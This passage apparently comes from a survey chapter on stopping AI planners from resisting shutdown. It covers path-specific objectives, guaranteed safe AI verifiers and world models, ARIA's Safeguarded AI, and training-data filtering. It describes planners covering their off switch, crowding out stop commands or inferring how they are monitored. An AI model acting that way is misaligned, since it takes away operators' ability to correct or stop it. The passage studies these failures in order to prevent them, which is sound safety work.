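Safe interruptibility concerns what an agent learns from past interruptions. A planner with an accurate model of its switch could still work out in advance that covering the switch would help it get more reward. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives a way to spot such incentives. In its diagrams, an arrow runs from each variable to the variables it directly affects. An agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if a chain of arrows leads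 from its action through that variable to its reward.

The warehouse robot from the section on hand-written ontologies, which has to move two boxes while someone may press its switch, has this diagram:

- action → box positions → reward
- action → switch covered → power stays on → reward
- box positions → switch covered

The third line is there because a box against the wall can hide the switch. The method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) would remove both arrows that point to "switch covered" when calculating the robot's score. The planner then evaluates each plan as if the switch were in the state it would have been in under some default behaviour, such as leaving the switch alone.

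In the earlier example, covering the switch first raised the plan's chance of success from 66% to 95%. With the arrows removed, the planner treats the switch as exposed throughout. Covering it then only adds a ninth action with a 5% risk of a press, which lowers the predicted chance of success to 0.95<sup>9</sup>, or about 63%, so the planner does not cover it.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot fetching an ice cream. The long path earns 1, because the ice cream melts on the way. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the robot can push that person into a river. An ordinary planner does so. Under the path-specific objective, the planner calculates its score as if the person stays on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the robot takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the robot takes the short path. Its model still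 contains the person, and it responds to where the person is.

This avoids the main difficulty of omission, since the designer doesn't have to make the model inaccurate or search it for stand-ins. But the designer has to know which variables to protect and every arrow that leads to them. Estimating the altered score is also difficult because, as Farquhar and colleagues explain, experiments alone cannot identify these effects beyond a single time step. The designer needs further assumptions, or a simulator good enough to show what would have happened to the switch under the default behaviour.

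The method also removes only the incentive, so it works best for things that are hard to damage by accident. In a simulated news service with 10 types of user and 10 types of article, Farquhar and colleagues removed the recommender's incentive to change users' preferences. Preferences drifted less, with little loss of accuracy. They didn't stop drifting because the simulated users grew to like whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their preferences somewhat.

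For the same reason, cutting the arrows to the stop commands would not keep the data-centre planner from crowding them out.

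## Scoped world models in guaranteed safe AI

The data-centre planner crowds out the stop commands without representing them, so nothing in its own model could reveal the problem. A separate check could, if it used a model that includes the stop commands. Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for such checks. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined it.

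A guaranteed safe system has three components besides the AI itself. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI affects its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The guarantee holds only relative to the world model, so if the model is wrong, the AI can be dangerous even though the proof is valid.

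In the formal definition, a policy *π* takes everything the AI has observed and done and returns a probability for each possible next action. The world model *m* takes a state of the world and an action, and returns one or more probability distributions over what happens next. The specification *ψ* assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy and a world model. The verifier calculates or estimates *ψ*(*π*, *m*), and the system counts as guaranteed safe if the result falls within a permitted range. For a power grid, the number could be the probability that a line overloads within an hour, and the permitted range could be anything below one in a million.

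### How much the world model must cover

Dalrymple and colleagues write that the world model need not be complete, because the right level of detail depends on the specification and on where people use the AI. But under their definition, the model should cover all potential future effects of the AI and its environment that are relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of allowing for too much.

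The statements are compatible only if the designer can tell which effects are relevant, and the designer cannot determine that from a small model alone. For example, stop commands are relevant even to a specification that covers only the privacy of customers' data if the data centre's operators would respond to a leak by stopping the planner. Somebody must therefore consider leaks, operators and stop commands together before the designer can safely leave the stop commands out.

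Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish "task sufficiency" from "safety sufficiency" in their survey *Towards Safe World Models*. Two histories may lead to the same predicted reward but differ in a variable that the system needs to choose a safe action. They warn that a model built for its task, like MuZero's, may omit facts that matter for safety. Designers who want to hide the off switch from a planner are hoping for this kind of omission.

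### The planner's model and the verifier's model

Leaving the hardware out of the planner's world model may remove a motive for the planner to protect it. But omitting it from the verifier's model prevents checks that involve the hardware, because the specification can refer only to things in that model. For example, if the verifier's model has no stop commands, the specification cannot require the planner not to block them.

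The formal definition allows the two models to differ. The verifier uses *m*, while any world model the planner has is part of *π*, and the framework doesn't require *π* to be interpretable. A designer could therefore combine a planner that has no concept of the switch with a verifier whose model includes it.

Some designs use the same model to plan and to verify plans. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a classical planner can verify its own plans by searching only for those that reach the goal and satisfy the specification. The two-box warehouse planner could guarantee in this way that the boxes never end up at the same location. But its 45 states don't include the switch on the wall at C, so it could not guarantee that a box never blocks that switch.

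Even with separate models, training can pass information from the verifier to the planner. In his first thesis for the Safeguarded AI programme, Dalrymple lists two ways to use a verifier during training. One prevents the policy from considering actions that the verifier would reject. The other adds the verifier's counterexamples to the training data. A counterexample in which someone presses the switch and deliveries stop would give the planner the information the designer wanted to hide. Rejections reveal less, but a planner could still learn from them that something about location C matters.

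Dalrymple and colleagues propose one omission on the planner's side, in the AI that would search for the proofs. They suggest training it only on mathematics and computer science and letting it interact only with a theorem-proving program. It would then have no significant knowledge of the outside world, which they expect to restrict its potential for power-seeking. A few hundred lines of human-written code can check its proofs, so nobody has to trust the AI. However, the computer science literature covers servers, operating systems and power failures, so this training would hide the outside world much better than hardware.

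Dalrymple and colleagues want the verifier's world model to include more hardware, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the chips that the proofs did not cover. To address this weakness, Tegmark and Omohundro proposed in 2023 to build systems from simple modules, such as sensors and processors, each with a proof based on physics that it works as specified and reveals tampering. Dalrymple and colleagues consider AI hardware with a provable time limit or a remote kill switch a feasible early application. The kill switch is then part of the specification, and safety doesn't depend on the planner being unaware of it.

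### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. The right-hand column below applies each level to a server that can fail.

| Level | World model | How someone could check that it allows for server failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data and the AI's design | No model to examine |
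| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Try cases and look at the predictions |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models with probabilities | Test whether it gives enough weight to a human-made model in which the server fails |
| 3 | Causal models with probabilities that human experts have fully audited | Read the variables and the links between them |
| 4 | A model with a proof that it is a sound abstraction of physical laws | Check the proof |
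| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Unnecessary, because the proof excludes no failure |

One system can mix levels, for example by modelling its sensors rigorously and its social surroundings more loosely. The higher levels are much harder to reach. Engineers already write models by hand for aircraft controllers, but Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could write one by hand that is accurate enough for an AI that deals with human users or the world economy. They suggest that language models could write these models as programs and people could audit them, which might reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4.

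### Sound abstraction

A sound abstraction is a coarse model that allows for everything the detailed system can do. Let *X* be the set of detailed states and *A* the set of coarse ones. Three functions connect them:

- *f* : *X* → Δ*X* gives the probabilities of the next detailed state.
- *g* : *A* → Δ*A* does the same for coarse states.
- *a* : *X* → P*A* gives the set of coarse states that can describe a detailed state.

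The abstraction is sound if

*f* ∘ *a* ⪯ *a* ∘ *g*

where ∘ means "and then". On the left, the real system takes a step and then someone describes the result coarsely. On the right, someone describes the starting state coarsely and then the coarse model takes a step. The symbol ⪯ requires the right side to allow for whatever can happen on the left.

A sound abstraction must include every event that can happen, but it may also include events that never do. A designer can therefore drop a variable without knowing its value, as long as the coarse model allows for every effect the variable could have. Bisimulation, by contrast, requires the coarse model to match the system it describes.

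### A power-grid controller whose server can fail

Suppose a controller helps to balance an electricity grid by managing a battery on a power line that overloads when the load reaches 10 units. Each minute, demand either stays the same or adds one unit. The controller can subtract one unit by discharging the battery, but its command has no effect if the server is down. If the load is 8 and the controller decides to discharge, the possible loads a minute later are as follows:

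| Case | Possible loads |
|---|---|
| Real line, server running | 7 or 8 |
| Real line, server down | 8 or 9 |
| Coarse model that ignores the server | 7 or 8 |
| Coarse model in which any command may be lost | 7, 8 or 9 |

Neither coarse model has a variable for the server. The one that ignores the server is unsound, because it excludes a load of 9. A verifier that uses it can prove that a controller discharging at 8 or above will never overload the line, but in reality a two-minute outage could raise the load from 8 to 10.

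The model in which any command may be lost is sound for these failures. The verifier can't use it to prove that the controller is safe, because two commands in a row might be lost. The engineers learn from this that safety depends on something other than the controller's decisions. They could add a mechanical relay that lowers the load by 3 by cutting off a factory as soon as the load reaches 9. The load then never reaches 10 even if every command is lost, and the verifier can prove this without representing the server.

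A broken or hacked server may also send wrong commands. If it charges the battery instead of discharging it, the battery adds one unit on top of demand, and the load can jump from 8 to 10 before the relay acts. The verifier's model has to allow for that as well, and the relay has to trip at 8. The verifier can leave the server out only if its model allows for every kind of loss of control at every step.

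The same proof covers deliberate shutdown, because a stopped controller affects the line just as a crashed one does. If a planner also used this model, it would have no motive to guard its off switch, because no action in the model makes a lost command less likely. Unlike Orseau and Armstrong's agent, it could still prepare for losing control, for example by keeping the load at 6 whenever possible.

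But the model supports only specifications about the line. If the operators also require that they can always stop the controller, the verifier needs a model of how stop commands reach the server and how the controller's own network traffic might delay them. Allowing any command to be lost doesn't help, because that covers what happens when control fails but not whether the controller can prevent the operators from shutting it down.

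### People without a theory of psychology

Dalrymple and colleagues treat human behaviour much as they treat the lost commands. They doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both accurate and easy to interpret, and observe that a highly accurate one would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They instead propose a nondeterministic world model, which lists a set of things a person might do without necessarily assigning them probabilities. The verifier must then show that the specification holds for all of them.

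For the grid, the model could state that an operator may stop the controller, restart it or leave it alone in any minute. Over an hour, this allows 3<sup>60</sup> sequences of operator actions. That is too many to check one by one, but a proof about the worst case in each minute covers them all. The model includes operators but not what they want or how to influence them, much like the limited models of people in Arbital's behaviorist genie.

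It is difficult to choose which human behaviours the model should allow. If a household robot's model allowed a person to throw themselves at the robot at any speed, no useful robot could be proved safe. But a proof that assumes people walk at no more than two metres per second doesn't cover someone who runs. Designers must also consider whether the AI could cause people to act outside the model's assumptions, as Holtman's paperclip agent did by threatening them.

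### What a wrong model does to the guarantee

A simple formula in the paper shows how errors in the world model weaken a proof. Suppose a policy provably meets the specification for *n* steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step. The policy then meets the specification in the real world with probability at least

(1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>

For *ε* = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, this is about 0.37. A controller that acts once a minute takes 1,000 steps in under 17 hours. A 99% guarantee over the same period would require an *ε* of about 0.00001.

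Under this formula, leaving out the server weakens the guarantee. If the server is down for one minute in every 1,000, the model that ignores outages has an *ε* of about 0.001 from them alone, and the guarantee falls to 37%. The actual risk may be much lower, since most outages won't overload the line, but a proof that ignores outages cannot establish that. The model with lost commands already allows for outages, so they add nothing to its *ε*.

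Engineers also cannot simply estimate *ε* from ordinary operation, because the relevant error rate is the one for the actions the planner chooses. Wang and colleagues point out that a planner can favour actions whose outcomes its model predicts too optimistically. If the verifier's model has the same optimistic errors, the planner will tend to choose plans where both models are wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest deploying an AI for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. Shorter periods make the proof easier, but they don't improve the formula's result by themselves, because ten periods of 100 steps still multiply to 0.37. The overall risk falls only if the reviews between periods find and correct errors. A planner that can represent the reviews may also have a reason to influence them.

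### Objections

In an online discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, one commenter considered an AI that writes programs for people to run, under a specification that forbids it to take over their computers. The verifier's model would have to distinguish safe programs from those that exploit a zero-day, a flaw the software's makers don't yet know about. The commenter thought this would take nearly as much intelligence as the AI has.

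Erring on the side of caution doesn't solve this. Suppose one program in 1,000 exploits a flaw, the model can't be used to identify which one, and the specification allows a risk of at most one in a million. The verifier must then reject all 1,000 programs. It could approve some without first proving that the computer has no flaws, if it accepted only simple programs that provably stay within well-understood operations. That would work for some software, but it would rule out much of what people want from the AI.

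A defender of the framework replied that the model only has to predict the variables in the specification, and only for outputs the AI might produce. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given size without modelling the climate. Similarly, a fairly simple model might be enough to prove that an AI never copies itself to another computer or never tampers with a certain sensor. The commenter answered that many intermediate causes can affect a safety variable, so predicting it may be as hard as predicting everything.

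The grid example suggests when each of them is right. The relay limits the load whatever happens upstream, so the model can ignore most intermediate causes. A program running on someone's computer has no such barrier between it and the harm it could cause, unless the computer's own hardware and software provide one.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects more broadly that formal verification derives guarantees from fully specified rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of such rules. Even if they did, it would be very difficult to measure initial conditions accurately enough to prove strong guarantees about the real world. He adds that engineers have understood these limits for decades.

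Dalrymple and colleagues had already conceded part of this, writing that physical laws alone cannot determine whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. They want the model to include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. They also argue that an AI can reliably carry out a complicated and dangerous plan only if the world is predictable enough to model. But this shows at most that the AI could have an accurate model. A verifier cannot use a model inside a neural network unless somebody can extract it in a form that people can audit.

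DNA synthesis shows how much the specification affects what a verifier must model. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that requiring companies to prove the DNA they make is safe for humans is asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues include an ambitious screening system of that type among their examples, but they also include a much easier one, a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the specification is a fixed list of forbidden sequences, the verifier needs to model the machine and the list, but not the human body. However, such a specification offers no protection against a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

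### The Safeguarded AI programme

Before he joined ARIA, the British research agency, Dalrymple proposed the open agency architecture, named after Eric Drexler's open agency model. Drexler's model divides an AI system into separate parts for specifying a task, solving it and checking the solution. In Dalrymple's plan, advanced AI would help people build a detailed formal model of the world. Another AI would train inside that model and could act only by submitting policies for verification. Instead of a shutdown button, Dalrymple suggested a timer, with a reward that turns negative after a deadline so that the AI has no reason to continue.

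ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme began as a smaller version of this plan. Its first thesis, which Dalrymple published in February 2024, describes a "gatekeeper", an AI that models the consequences of another AI's actions and keeps them within agreed limits. The programme had three parts: tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning to produce the models and the verified controllers, and applications. Dalrymple hoped to show in at least one narrow domain that a verified controller could outperform existing methods. A stretch goal was software to turn a verified neural network into a program that faithfully carries out the verified function, because otherwise a proof about the mathematical function might not apply to what the server runs.

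The programme changed course in November 2025. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said each new frontier model over the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the skills that the machine-learning part was supposed to develop. ARIA stopped selecting a team for that part shortly before applications closed, and Dalrymple thought it more likely than not that no team would have won anyway. His leading idea for a demonstration was now a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

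Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, has since become programme director. In the second *Safeguarded AI* thesis, Ammann (2026) explains that ARIA moved £18 million from machine learning to the tools. She also thinks a timely international agreement to use gatekeepers is less likely than before, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It is due to end in late 2027. An earlier American programme, HACMS, gives some grounds for confidence, because its formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

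This shift makes the world models easier to write, since a firewall's model needs the code and the attacker's possible moves but no theory of the economy. It also makes computers the main subject of the verifier's model. Ammann plans to extend the work to verifying software against models of the chips it runs on, which would cover the kind of hardware attack that defeated earlier proofs.

Both theses include run-time checks, in which a monitor compares observations with the world model to detect errors that the proof missed. Ammann describes systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, and wants the certificate to cover all three. On the power line, a monitor that uses the model without server failures would raise an alarm if the load rose from 8 to 9 after a command to discharge, because that model predicts 7 or 8. The monitor would have to run on separate hardware,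 or an outage could stop it too. A monitor that uses the model with lost commands would raise no alarm, because that model permits a load of 9. Engineers who want to detect outages as well as survive them need to put the server back into the monitor's model.

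## Filtering training data

Engineers write a monitor's model, so they can choose whether to include a server in it. A language-model agent instead learns about servers and their operators from its training text, so a designer who wants it to lack those concepts has to change that text. Data filtering means removing documents or passages on a subject before a model trains on them.

### How a filter works

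O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used a filter to keep language models ignorant of biology related to biological weapons. As a safe substitute for truly dangerous knowledge, they chose published virology and similar research. Their pipeline had four parts:

1. **Blocklist.** A large language model extracted scientific terms from 15,231 papers on the subject. The researchers kept a term only if these papers, rather than general biology papers, accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences. That left 6,178 terms, such as "phlebovirus" and "viral assembly". A program then searched every training document for them, and let through the 92% or so that contained fewer than two.
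2. **Classifier.** A smaller language model gave each remaining document a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it was to be on the subject. It had learned to do this from about 198,000 labelled documents. Most of the examples on the subject were scientific papers, so the researchers also had some rewritten as lectures, exams and news articles.
3. **Threshold.** The pipeline removed a document if any part of it scored above a set threshold. The researchers set this at 0.0105, which removed about 5% of the documents in the later stage of training. A threshold of 0.5 would have removed about 2%.
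4. **Stages.** The models first trained on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of general web text, and then on 50 billion tokens with more science and question-answering. Both stages need a filter, or the later one can teach what the earlier one left out.

The whole pipeline added less than 1% to the computing cost of training.

A filter's recall is the share of documents on the subject that it catches. Its precision is the share of the documents it catches that are on the subject. In tests, the blocklist had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44% to 58%. Adding a classifier improves precision by clearing harmless documents that the blocklist caught. It cannot improve recall, because it checks only the documents that the blocklist caught. If the classifier catches 98% of the documents on the subject that reach it, the pipeline's recall falls to about 96%. A low classifier threshold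 keeps this loss small.

A filter with excellent recall can still miss a lot of text. Suppose 1% of a 500-billion-token training set, or 5 billion tokens, concerns AI, and a filter catches 99% of those tokens. The remaining 50 million would fill about 400 novels. To leave less than a million, the filter would need a recall above 99.98%. If the training set had 15 trillion tokens and the same share concerned AI, a filter with 99% recall would miss 1.5 billion.

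A filter with high recall also removes a lot of harmless text. The blocklist flagged 8.42% of the documents in the first stage of training. If only 1% of the documents were on the subject and the blocklist caught 98% of those, about 88% of the documents it flagged would be on other subjects.

### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The "strong filter" removed every document that the blocklist flagged. The "weak filter" did the same in the first stage but also used the classifier in the second. All the models trained on the same number of tokens.

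The researchers tested for hazardous knowledge with four-choice questions, so guessing would score about 25%. One test displayed all four answers and excluded 405 questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone. The other test displayed only the question and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer.

| Model | Documents removed (first stage, second stage) | Hazardous knowledge, options shown | Hazardous knowledge, options hidden | General ability, average of four tests |
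|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 8.4%, 9.4% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 8.4%, 5.0% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden, but kept around half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing when the options were shown. They may have kept some knowledge or used hints in the answers that the researchers had failed to remove. Filtering hardly changed the models' general ability.

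The researchers then tried to restore the removed knowledge by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of documents. They trained the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subject. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within several hundred steps, but the filtered models resisted fine-tuning for more than ten times as long. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore their hazardous knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal processing of harmful material.

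Supplying the facts in the prompt was much more effective. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each question with its abstract. The filtered models answered well because they could still use facts in the prompt that they had not learned in training. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the supplied text, so it complements filtering. No combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

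O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding documents with false biology, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to dislodge than ignorance. Fine-tuning on these documents often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous knowledge instead. They suspect that the documents helped the models guess by making them more familiar with the subject. Adding documents that claim nobody can switch off a server might likewise teach a model the concept of switching one off.

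### Filtering out talk about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the omission of operators and shutdown. The researchers tested whether training a language model on text about badly behaved AI systems makes it behave badly. They used the same model size as O'Brien and colleagues, with a first training stage of 500 billion tokens and a second of 50 billion, and removed most discussion of AI from one model's training text.

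Their blocklist has nearly 700 terms. Some are enough on their own to get a document removed, including "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" and "transformer", the name of the network design behind most language models. Other terms count only in combination: a document is removed if it contains both a term for an intelligent machine, such as "robot", and a word like "kills", "dangerous" or "goals". The list flagged 9.30% of the text in the first stage and 7.88% in the second. The researchers replaced the removed text by repeating some of the remaining documents.

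The researchers accepted many false alarms in exchange for high recall. A search for "transformer", for example, would also catch articles about electrical equipment. They aimed to catch all 230 documents they had labelled as describing misbehaving AI or similar conflicts. But even if a filter catches every document in a random sample of 230, it could still miss about 1.3% of such material, or 65 million tokens out of 5 billion. The true rate could be higher, since the researchers tuned the list of search terms on these documents.

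To measure behaviour, they wrote 4,174 questions that each put the model in the position of an AI choosing between two actions. The misaligned action would help with many goals, for instance by letting the AI avoid shutdown or gain resources. Some questions came from articles about AI safety and the rest from textbooks.

They also trained models on extra machine-written documents, which made up about 1% of the training text. In these documents, AI systems faced situations like those in the article questions, behaving well in some documents and badly in others. The researchers made no such documents for the textbook questions. The table gives the share of misaligned choices. Its last column is for models that had also been through post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

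| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Unfiltered, plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Unfiltered, plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Filtered, plus well-behaved AIs | 4% | 4% | 7% |

Filtering reduced misaligned choices, but adding documents about well-behaved AIs to unfiltered text reduced them far more. Doing both helped slightly more, though most of that extra benefit disappeared after post-training. After post-training, the model trained on extra stories of bad behaviour behaved better than the one trained on filtered text. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can more easily correct behaviour that a model has already learned to represent.

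These percentages measure behaviour and do not show that any model lacks the concept of AI or of shutdown. Tice and colleagues say the filtered model keeps basic knowledge of AI. Each question also describes its situation in ordinary English, so a model could follow it without having read about AI. Personality tests give weak evidence of missing knowledge. When told it was an AI, the filtered model gave answers closer to random than the other models did, which the researchers interpret as a poor grasp of how an AI system should behave.

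The documents that improved behaviour most also explain the misaligned option and why the AI rejected it, so they teach the model more about the subject that the designer wants to remove. If good behaviour is the goal, this evidence favours teaching the model about that subject over filtering it out. However, the evidence comes from small models, with one training run for each mixture, tested on simple two-option questions that resemble the added documents.

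The timing of the training text also matters. In one experiment, Tice and colleagues added the documents about well-behaved AIs only in a final stage of a billion tokens, where they made up half the text. This cut misaligned choices on the article questions from 45% to about 1%. Documents that a filter misses might therefore do more harm near the end of training than at the beginning.

### Removing words instead of documents

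Removing whole documents is a crude way to remove a subject, since a document on one subject can contain a few sentences on another. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, learned some basic French from short quotations in English documents. A document filter would have to delete many English pages to prevent that.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) filters individual tokens instead. Rathi and Radford tried to remove medicine from a model's training while keeping biology. Their classifier uses the words on both sides of each token, because "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. They then apply either loss masking or removal to the medical tokens. With loss masking, the tokens stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. With removal, a placeholder also replaces them in the input. Removal is better suited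 to an omission, because a model can still learn something about what masked words mean if they stay in its input.

Rathi and Radford measured the effect of filtering by calculating how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. At 1.8 billion parameters, their largest model size, an unfiltered model would need about one-thirtieth of the filtered model's compute to match document filtering, and less than one seven-thousandth to match token removal. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. The filtered models did about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, and one of them described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

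The filtered models still carried some information about which words were medical. Rathi and Radford trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity, to tell medical tokens from others. The probes worked almost as well on filtered models as on unfiltered ones, and the gap shrank as the models grew. But on filtered models, the probes were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. The researchers' explanation is that a filtered model can recognise words it has not trained on, even if it has learned little about them.

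This helps if developers want the model to refuse medical questions. After being trained to refuse them, models filtered by token removal did so about twice as often as unfiltered ones and still answered ordinary requests. It is a problem if developers want to keep shutdown out of a planner's world model, because the planner could use "the subject I know nothing about" as a stand-in for shutdown. If jobs tended to fail after messages full of unfamiliar words, a planner that kept learning could learn to avoid whatever led to those messages.

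### Confining a subject to removable parameters

A model still learns from any text the filter misses. *Gradient Routing* (2024) proposes limiting the effect of that text by controlling where in the network the model learns each subject. For each piece of text, training calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each parameter that would improve the model's prediction. Gradient routing multiplies parts of this calculation by chosen weights, usually 1 or 0. A weight of 0 stops the text from changing parameters through that part of the calculation.

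Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. They reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject and treat the training text in three ways:

- Text labelled as on the subject changes only the reserved parameters.
- Text labelled as off the subject passes through the network with the reserved parameters set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
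- Text with no confident label trains the whole network as usual.

At the end, the engineers set the reserved parameters to zero permanently, which removes most of what the model knew about the subject.

The method works even when the labels miss a lot of text. Once the reserved parameters have begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the subject mostly changes them too. Shilov and colleagues tested this by training a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, and then removing the Spanish. In one run, they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The remaining network knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. They call the ratio of these two numbers leakage:

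965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

By this definition, an ordinary filter has a leakage of 100%, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. At a leakage of 0.7%, the model would learn about as much from the 50 million missed tokens about AI in the earlier example as it would normally learn from 335,000 tokens. But that rate comes from a very small model and from two languages, which are easier to separate than shutdown and the rest of computing because their words are largely different. Leakage did fall as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

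In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues used masking to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They compared it with two models trained on filtered data, one without the articles labelled as biology and the other also without those on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any given level of general performance, the masked model was worse at predicting biology text than either filtered model. Masking needed about 5% to 6% more computing to reach the same general performance.

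The masked model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to match an unfiltered model in biology again. The model trained with the stricter filter also needed 92 million, and the one trained with the weaker filter needed 85 million. A model that had gone through unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge after training, needed only 13 million. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use facts supplied in its prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect their method to have the same weakness.

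Masking also produces two models from one training run, one with the reserved parameters and one without. Shilov and colleagues suggest giving the full model to trusted users, such as medical researchers. A designer of guaranteed safe AI might use the model without knowledge of shutdown as the planner, and the full model to help write the verifier's model.

### Why shutdown is harder to filter than virology

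Hardly anyone uses a virology term like "phlebovirus" in a document about something else. But the words for shutdown are everyday ones such as "off", "stop", "power", "down" and "switch", and so are the words for operators, such as "staff", "user" and "manager". These would fail the blocklist's test that at least 40% of a term's uses come from documents on the subject. Filtering on the AI terms that Tice and colleagues chose would also miss many documents about shutdown and operators. For example, a news item might report that a hospital's booking system was down for an hour because a contractor had unplugged the wrong cable. It doesn't mention AI, but a model can learn from it that computers need power, that people can cut that power and that work then stops.

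A token filter that reads the context could recognise this sentence, but someone would have to decide how much of it to remove. Deleting only "unplugged" would leave the contractor, the cable and the hour without bookings in the text. Deleting every sentence like it would remove much of the information a model needs to write software, run a data centre or help someone with a frozen laptop. O'Brien and colleagues could tolerate false alarms because their models didn't need virology for other tasks.

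Shutdown is also easier to work out from other knowledge. A model is unlikely to deduce the effect of a flu virus mutation it has never read about, but if it understands electrical machines, it can deduce that people can switch computers off. The filter would have to remove that understanding too. Rathi and Radford point out that some text improves a model's ability in a subject without directly containing knowledge of it, and a filter that looks for the subject will miss such text.

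O'Brien and colleagues suggest a related distinction. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but fails for general tendencies that don't depend on precise facts. They base this partly on earlier studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful answers. If they are right, filtering could keep a model from learning the exact design of a data centre's emergency stop, but not an inclination to keep working despite interruptions, which it could learn from stories about persistent athletes, soldiers or shopkeepers.

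A model would also relearn shutdown more easily than hazardous biology. O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle to restoring knowledge of hazardous biology may be finding good text. The dataset they used, along with its tests, reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make. Text about switching off computers is free and appears in ordinary manuals, emails and error messages, so a company could accidentally restore the concept by fine-tuning a model on its own records.

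Using only text from before a cut-off date, as with a language model trained on text from before 1931, avoids having to identify which documents discuss the subject, but it also removes nearly everything written about modern computing. For a general agent, it is more practical to filter out detailed information about its own installation, such as where the emergency stop is, which channel carries its commands and how the operators monitor the system. These details appear in few documents and are hard to guess. A planner without them would still know that people can switch computers off, but would know less about how to stop its own operators from doing so. Tice and colleagues similarly suggest filtering out descriptions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, which could help the model infer when someone is watching.

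## How an omitted concept can return

A planner trained without text about its emergency stop may still learn that it has one. It could infer this from text that the filter left in, or read about the stop while doing its task. It could also learn a proxy for the stop because having one improves its performance on the task.

### Working it out from what remains

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model can recover a fact that no single training document states. They gave five real cities invented names, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 documents for each city. The documents gave only distances and directions to known cities at least 2,000 km away, such as the distance from City 50337 to Sydney.

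When the researchers then asked which city an invented name stood for, the models gave the right answer 56% of the time on average. They also put 57% probability on the right local food when the other options came from neighbouring countries, although the fine-tuning documents never mentioned food. The researchers call this inductive out-of-context reasoning, because the evidence is scattered across the training documents and isn't in the prompt when the model answers. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the documents in the prompt, without letting the models reason step by step, the models essentially failed. The models therefore probably identified the cities during training, and they wrote no reasoning that a monitor could have read.

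In another test, the models trained on the results of single coin flips. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. After training, 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models gave probabilities that revealed which coin they had trained on. In the earlier example, 95% of jobs finished with the server-room door bolted and 85.5% with it open. By a calculation similar to the one for the coins, about 60 job records are enough to tell these rates apart. A filter that looks for text about shutdown would not remove these records, because each one reports only that a job finished or failed.

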